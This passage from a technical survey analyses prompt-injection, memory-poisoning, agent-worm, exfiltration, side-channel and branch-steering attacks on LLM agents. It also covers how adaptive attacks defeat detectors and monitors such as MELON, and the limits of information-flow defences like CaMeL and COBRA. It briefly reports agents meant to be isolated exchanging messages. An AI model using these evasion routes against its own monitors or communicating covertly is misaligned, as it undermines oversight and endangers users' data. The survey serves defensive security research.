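All these schemes track the text an agent reads, but someone can also influence an agent by changing which text it reads. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that several parties write to, where search results depend partly on links between records. In one example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. Another agent that shares the memory adds six links that move an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results, and the money goes to the wrong author. A check on the records' origins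 passes because every record the paying agent reads is authentic.

This is an implicit flow, like the branch that revealed a secret bit without copying it. The attacker's links affect which records arrive, but none of the attacker's text arrives with them. This flow also resembles the gateway that Conflux can't account for.

One of the search methods they studied, Personalized PageRank, imagines a walker who starts at the names mentioned in the question, follows links at random, and jumps back to the start with probability α at each step. Records that the walker visits more often rank higher. If an attacker adds a link of weight 1 from each starting point *s* to a chosen record, the record's score rises by approximately

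κ = (1 − α) × Σ over *s* of π(*s*) / (1 + str(*s*))

where π(*s*) is the starting point's score and str(*s*) is the total weight of its existing links. The record enters the results if κ exceeds the gap between its score and that of the last record selected.

In one test question, α was 0.5. Four starting points had a score of about 0.001 and a link weight of 3, and a fifth had a score of 0.012 and a link weight of 20. Then

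κ ≈ 0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21) ≈ 0.00079

The gap was 0.00076, so the formula predicted that the wrong record would get in, and it did, in fifth place. On a graph with predictions fixed before the attack, the method ranked the vulnerable questions almost perfectly. An operator can therefore use it to find exposed questions before anyone attacks.

An attacker doesn't always need direct access to the links. Adding short passages of ordinary text changed the selection for 36.5% of 200 test questions, even though none of the attacker's passages appeared in the results. Another memory system, Graphiti, can rank facts by how often people mention them. Resubmitting a few of the victim's own facts to it caused the agent to give wrong answers to 70% of the 66 questions it had previously answered correctly.

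Discarding results that are close to suspicious links makes retrieval worse, because the attacker can make those links end beside the records the victim needs. In one test, the correct record remained in the results for 50% of questions with no defence and 17% with this filter.

Fei and colleagues propose instead that a writer's link should count in another party's search only if it touches one of that writer's own records. With this rule, the correct record survived for about 59% of questions, the same as when the researchers removed the attack links by hand. The rule did not measurably harm ordinary searches on that memory, and it preserved all but one of the 66 answers in Graphiti.

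The rule limits influence without eliminating it. For PageRank, the total change in the scores of everyone else's records is at most

(2/α) × (*ω*(*A*) + *ω*′(*A*))

where *A* is the set of the attacker's records that the new links touch, and *ω* and *ω*′ are the scores before and after the change, counting only walks that start outside the attacker's records. The bound assumes that the change leaves the starting weights alone. An attacker whose records score well for a question therefore still has some influence over what else appears. A strict label would have to treat every search result as influenced by everyone who can write to the index. For a search of the open web, that means everyone.

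### Whether distance protects an agent

Delegation and shared memory can turn a single assistant into a network in which a secret may be several agents away from an attacker. *Topology Matters: Measuring Memory Leakage in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested whether that distance reduces leakage. In networks of four to six agents, one agent held private details in its memory and another tried to extract them over up to ten rounds. Networks in which every agent could message every other leaked the most, and chains leaked the least. Leakage was lower when the two agents were farther apart. It rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

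*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an attack by an outsider who sees only the final output, as in prompt extraction attacks on single applications. The attacker's query is written to make each agent add its own instructions to its answer and pass on what it received from earlier agents. A long chain gives little protection if each agent does this. The attack recovered system prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87% across a collection that included 810 synthetic applications.

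Injected instructions can spread the same way. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a message that an agent copies into a file it rereads on a schedule. When it later rereads the file, the agent sends the message to a shared channel, where another agent picks it up. A program searched the source code of three agent frameworks for paths from stored files to a model's context and found 31 files or similar stores that could carry such a message. Zha and Wang optimised the wording to survive summaries and paraphrases, and the message crossed three hops between different frameworks with no human action after the first message. They give no success rate for each hop, so the result shows that such a path works but not how reliably.

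A simple calculation reconciles these findings. Suppose each agent passes on a secret with probability *q*, independently of the others, and an attacker at distance *d* tries *n* times. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*ᵈ)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.5, one attempt succeeds half the time over one hop and about 3% of the time over five. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds over five hops would be about 96%. Real attempts are not independent, and the levelling-off in *Topology Matters* suggests that an approach that has failed once will often fail again. But if an attacker gets agents to copy text faithfully, *q* approaches 1 and the number of hops makes almost no difference.

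Leakage capacity doesn't fall as a chain of agents gets longer. If five agents in a chain can each send the next a 200-token reply, one pass along the chain can leak at most about 3,322 bits, the same as a single reply. A link that allows only yes or no would reduce that limit to one bit, wherever it was in the chain, unless another path bypassed it. A shared memory often creates such a path. If every agent can write to it and read from it, any two agents are at most two edges apart, however long the chain of messages between them.

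## What adaptive attackers do to the guarantees

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and keeps revising the input until an attack succeeds. The fence theorem, the argument for memory labels and LLMbda's noninterference theorem each cover every input that meets its assumptions, so their guarantees hold however many such inputs the attacker tries. To succeed, the attacker has to make an assumption false or do harm through a flow that the policy permits.

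A defence has no such protection if it depends on a model's judgement, whether the model classifies text as safe or infers the edges of a graph. Testing such a defence shows only how it handles the inputs tested. Suppose 1% of the possible wordings of an attack get past a detector. Testers who choose wordings at random will measure a success rate of about 1%, but an attacker who tries 300 wordings, each chosen independently at random, has a 95% chance that at least one works. An attacker who learns from failed attempts needs fewer.

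### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured this effect on twelve defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero, but they used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had designed for the defence in question. Nasr and colleagues instead used methods that try an input, observe the result and use it to choose the next one:

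- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to decide which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts.
- Human attackers, in this case more than 500 people in an online competition, rely on their own ideas.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
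|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Test that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
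| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The other ten were tested against prompt injection. The benchmarks differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 96% for adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign. A related model, SecAlign, had almost matched AuthGraph on AgentDojo without using a graph, but the Meta SecAlign results suggest that such a score may be a poor guide to how a defence performs when someone attacks it directly.

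On a subset of the scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the hundreds of human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore survive an automated search and still fail against a determined group, though this doesn't show that a single person would outperform the program.

None of the twelve defences enforces information flow by attaching labels to data and having ordinary code check them, so these results don't show whether FIDES or CaMeL would withstand adaptive attacks.

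MELON comes closest to the graph defences because it tests what caused a tool call. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same call again, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. This amounts to testing for an edge from the text to the tool. Nasr and colleagues defeated it with text that affected only the first run, so the test found no edge. AgentArmor's inferred edges and Sightline's attention measurements are vulnerable in the same way.

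### An edge the designer didn't draw

A proof that no path exists is valid only if the graph has an edge for every real flow. The automatic link previews that Lan and colleagues studied are easy to leave out of the graph. In the shop, a designer might draw the edge from the supplier's page W to the front agent A because A can call a tool that fetches the page. If the chat software also previews every link a customer mentions, the owner of any linked page can put text into A's context without a tool call. A monitor that labels only the results of tool calls would then treat the context as trusted and let the email go out.

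Dongol's fence theorem excludes this case by assuming that untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it. The software that runs AgentDojo meets this assumption because it carries out and checks every call and fetch itself. A perfect AgentDojo score therefore can't show whether untrusted content can bypass the monitor in a real product.

Lan and colleagues ran 480 attacks on a small assistant based on the Qwen2.5 7B model. In each, the user asked for a summary of a web page that had attack text in its title, description, body or links. The assistant sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of these runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the data left only through a network request and the reply to the user looked harmless, so a check on replies would have missed them.

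Some attacks sent the secret in one piece and worked in 238 of 240 runs. Others split it into four and worked in 185 of 240. Splitting the secret reduced the share of runs with recognisable sensitive data in the first request from 97% to 26%. The paper's figure for the first three requests is lower, at 16%, which can't be right because those three include the first.

The 88.1% figure is weak evidence about other products. The attacker was helped by having the secret in the model's context, a minimal system prompt and software that didn't clean the page text, but the attacks were simple and didn't adapt. The user also asked for the page in every run, so the experiment measures the effect of the text once it reaches the model, not how often designers overlook a preview.

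The researchers then tested several defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Model attempted the request | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Delimiters around the page text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to treat web content as data | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters and instruction | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for sensitive keywords in requests | 23% | 0% |
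| Filter for random-looking strings in requests | 0% | 0% |

The result for permitted domains is the clearest. The model attempted the request every time, and code always blocked it. This check protects the sink, so it works even if nobody knew about the edge that brought the text in. However, Lan and colleagues warn that an attacker could send data through a permitted site that is compromised or redirects visitors elsewhere.

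The results for the two filters are harder to interpret. The filters examine a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and 0% with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when the filter is on, but their description of the filter doesn't explain how the model would know. Some other difference between the conditions may be responsible, in which case these rows don't measure the filters' effect.

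Unexpected edges can also connect agents to each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages.

### Outside text with a trusted label

A graph can include every edge and still fail if a label is wrong. Dongol warns about the user's calendar, for example. A developer may well label it trusted because it belongs to the user, even though outsiders can send invitations. The monitor then registers no untrusted read when the agent reads the calendar, so the fence stays open. In Dongol's framework, a trusted input can also restore the agent's tools, so an invitation could in principle undo a fence that an earlier email had triggered.

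The same thing would happen in the shop if its product files K included descriptions written by suppliers. Every label check would work as designed and still allow the wrong email. It would be better to label each entry by who wrote it, so that only the shop's own notes are trusted.

Software can also mislabel data that started with the right label. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and colleagues mention a labelling flaw in which untrusted text becomes trusted when a program inserts it into a longer string. Their theorem rules out this kind of mistake in LLMbda's interpreter, but no theorem about an interpreter can establish that the calendar's initial label was right.

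Designs such as CaMeL also trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that someone may trick a user into supplying a harmful prompt. They propose screening each request for suspicious phrases and unusual text. Such a detector may stop careless attacks, but adaptive attacks got past all four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. Tallam and Miller's proposal for uploaded files is stronger because it corrects the label on the data, so the attacker's wording no longer matters. Every value from an upload would carry a tag recording its origin, and code would block its use in irreversible actions unless someone made an exception.

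### A tool that changes after the check

Stored instructions, delegated rights and tool suppliers can all change a graph after someone has checked it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a defence for agents that operate a computer through its screen. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of every tool description the user approves. If the supplier edits an approved description, the fingerprint no longer matches and the run stops.

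The fingerprint doesn't cover what the supplier's server does. MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, has 1,223 cases. In 1,210 of them, the attack changes which tool the agent calls or what it sends, and COBRA blocked them all. In the other 13, the agent makes the call it should, and the server does something harmful with it. A check on the agent's side can't distinguish these calls from calls to a harmless server.

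### Observers outside the graph

Noninterference protects a secret only from the observers in the model. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's own researchers analysed three ways to learn a secret indirectly:

- The agent contacts an outside server only if the secret meets some condition.
- An error occurs for some values of the secret and changes what the agent visibly does next.
- A program with access to a clock reveals the secret through timing.

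CaMeL has a strict mode in which labels also follow the conditions a step depends on, which covers the researchers' examples of the first two. Their timing example needs a clock, which CaMeL's interpreter doesn't provide. These measures handle the examples but aren't a proof, and Garby and colleagues later found two more leaks.

Tallam and Miller's claim that CaMeL leaves out side channels conflicts with this account, but their examples are still useful. In one, a program repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number specifies, so anyone with the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. One remedy they suggest is a cap on the number of repetitions, which lowers the leakage capacity without removing the leak. With a cap of seven, the observer can see any of eight counts, from zero to seven, so each run can leak up to three bits. Seven runs would have enough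 capacity for the shop's 20-bit discount code. They also suggest combining all the requests into one, which would hide the count, provided that the size of the combined request doesn't reveal it.

The observer in *PolicySniff* is a program that shares a graphics processor with the agent's model. It measures how its own work runs while the processor handles the model, and from this it infers which policy the agent is operating under. Rules about the agent's tools don't address this attack, because the observer never interacts with the agent and needs no injected text or visible tool call. To stop it, the operator would have to change how programs share the hardware.

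Dongol's theorems assume that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see. A reply that loads an image from the attacker's server would break that assumption, and the application graph would then need an edge from the reply to that server.

### False values in permitted fields

Some attacks don't violate any of the premises behind the guarantees. *CaMeLoT* notes that keeping untrusted text away from the planner may not stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into a correctly chosen call. If the shop's policy accepts dates from the supplier's page, it will also accept a false date that an attacker puts there.

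The same limit explains the two attacks that succeeded against Randori, the LLMbda agent, on a task where the user told it to pay whatever a file specified. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks outside the scope of information-flow control, because an agent would have to understand the file to tell a false bill from a real one. The labels did stop the payment when the researchers removed the agent's ability to endorse untrusted data, but that restriction also prevents the agent from paying genuine bills from a file.

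Garby and colleagues argue that this is the natural limit of such defences, because four independently built systems have the same remaining failures. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because CaMeL shares the payment failure, but the failure it has in common with FIDES and TACIT is different. In that case, the agent quoted a hotel review, and AgentDojo's scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack. The argument about payments is still convincing, since a policy that checks only where data came from must treat a real bill and a fake one from the same file alike.

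Sometimes the check never receives the value it needs. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of an online checkout that sends only item numbers, while the total appears on screen. COBRA can't reliably enforce a spending limit there, because the model reading the screen may mistake a price in an advertisement for the real total.

### Steering an agent between approved branches

An attacker can also influence which part of an approved plan runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it must write a branch in advance for every situation it expects, such as a website that opens with a cookie notice. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo had 3.7 branches on average, while the plans for computer tasks had 39.7. During the run, a quarantined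 model looks at the screen to answer queries in the plan, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model may classify it as one, and the agent then clicks on it and lands on a site the attacker chose. The plan already included a click on the cookie notice, so the attack adds no instruction to the plan. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels caused the model to return the wrong place to click.

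Foerster and colleagues tested two checks on the quarantined model's answers. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and caught the fake notice in simple advertisements, but not in interactive ones, where the attacker controls more of the code. The other used a second model to confirm the answer. That model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones, and the pixel attack got past it even when the researchers accepted many false alarms. Both checks estimate whether an answer is true, so they have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in detectors.

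Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL without the data-flow policies its designers intended it to have. They argue that such policies are hard to write for a screen, where the same click may close a window or confirm a payment.

They also argue that the fixed plan helps because an attacker can only choose among actions already in it. An attacker can misuse a routine step, such as closing a cookie notice, with one false answer, but diverting a bank transfer would take several false answers that fit a particular plan. The user can also inspect the plan before it runs.

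How much a one-bit limit helps depends on what the branches do. Suppose the shop's plan offers the customer a refund if the supplier's page lists the kettle as discontinued, and otherwise sends the delivery date. A false page can trigger the refund by changing a single yes-or-no answer. The limit protects a long secret fairly well, but it doesn't restrict how much money depends on that answer.

### Limits on what each branch may do

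COBRA responds to branch steering. Before the agent sees anything untrusted, the planner writes the branching plan and sets limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing web request and MCP tool call against the current branch's limits. In the shop example, the refund branch could allow only the account's own address and an amount no higher than the price paid. A false page could still trigger a refund, but it couldn't redirect the refund or raise it above that price.

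Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 101 tasks, some of them under several attacks. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier design with a separate planner and never against COBRA. COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the earlier design. Switching off a part of COBRA raised the attack success rate to between 55% and 100%, depending on the part.

The zero success rate has a narrow meaning, though, because an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment. A harmful choice within those limits wouldn't count. The researchers' stated goal is to prevent untrusted data from influencing which branch runs, but COBRA lets such data determine the branch if the result satisfies the limits. Their attacker knows how COBRA works but can't adapt to the particular plan, whereas the attacker in the study by Foerster and colleagues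 can roughly predict the plan.

Planning blind also lowers the task completion rate. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model.

The limits are only as precise as the planner's information about each site. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, COBRA at first had information only about which sites the agent could contact. It blocked all five attacks that sent requests to other sites, but all 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. When the researchers supplied a list of each site's operations, COBRA blocked all 19. WASP's other two attacks depended on the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post, and Zingrillo and colleagues say checks on requests cannot stop them.
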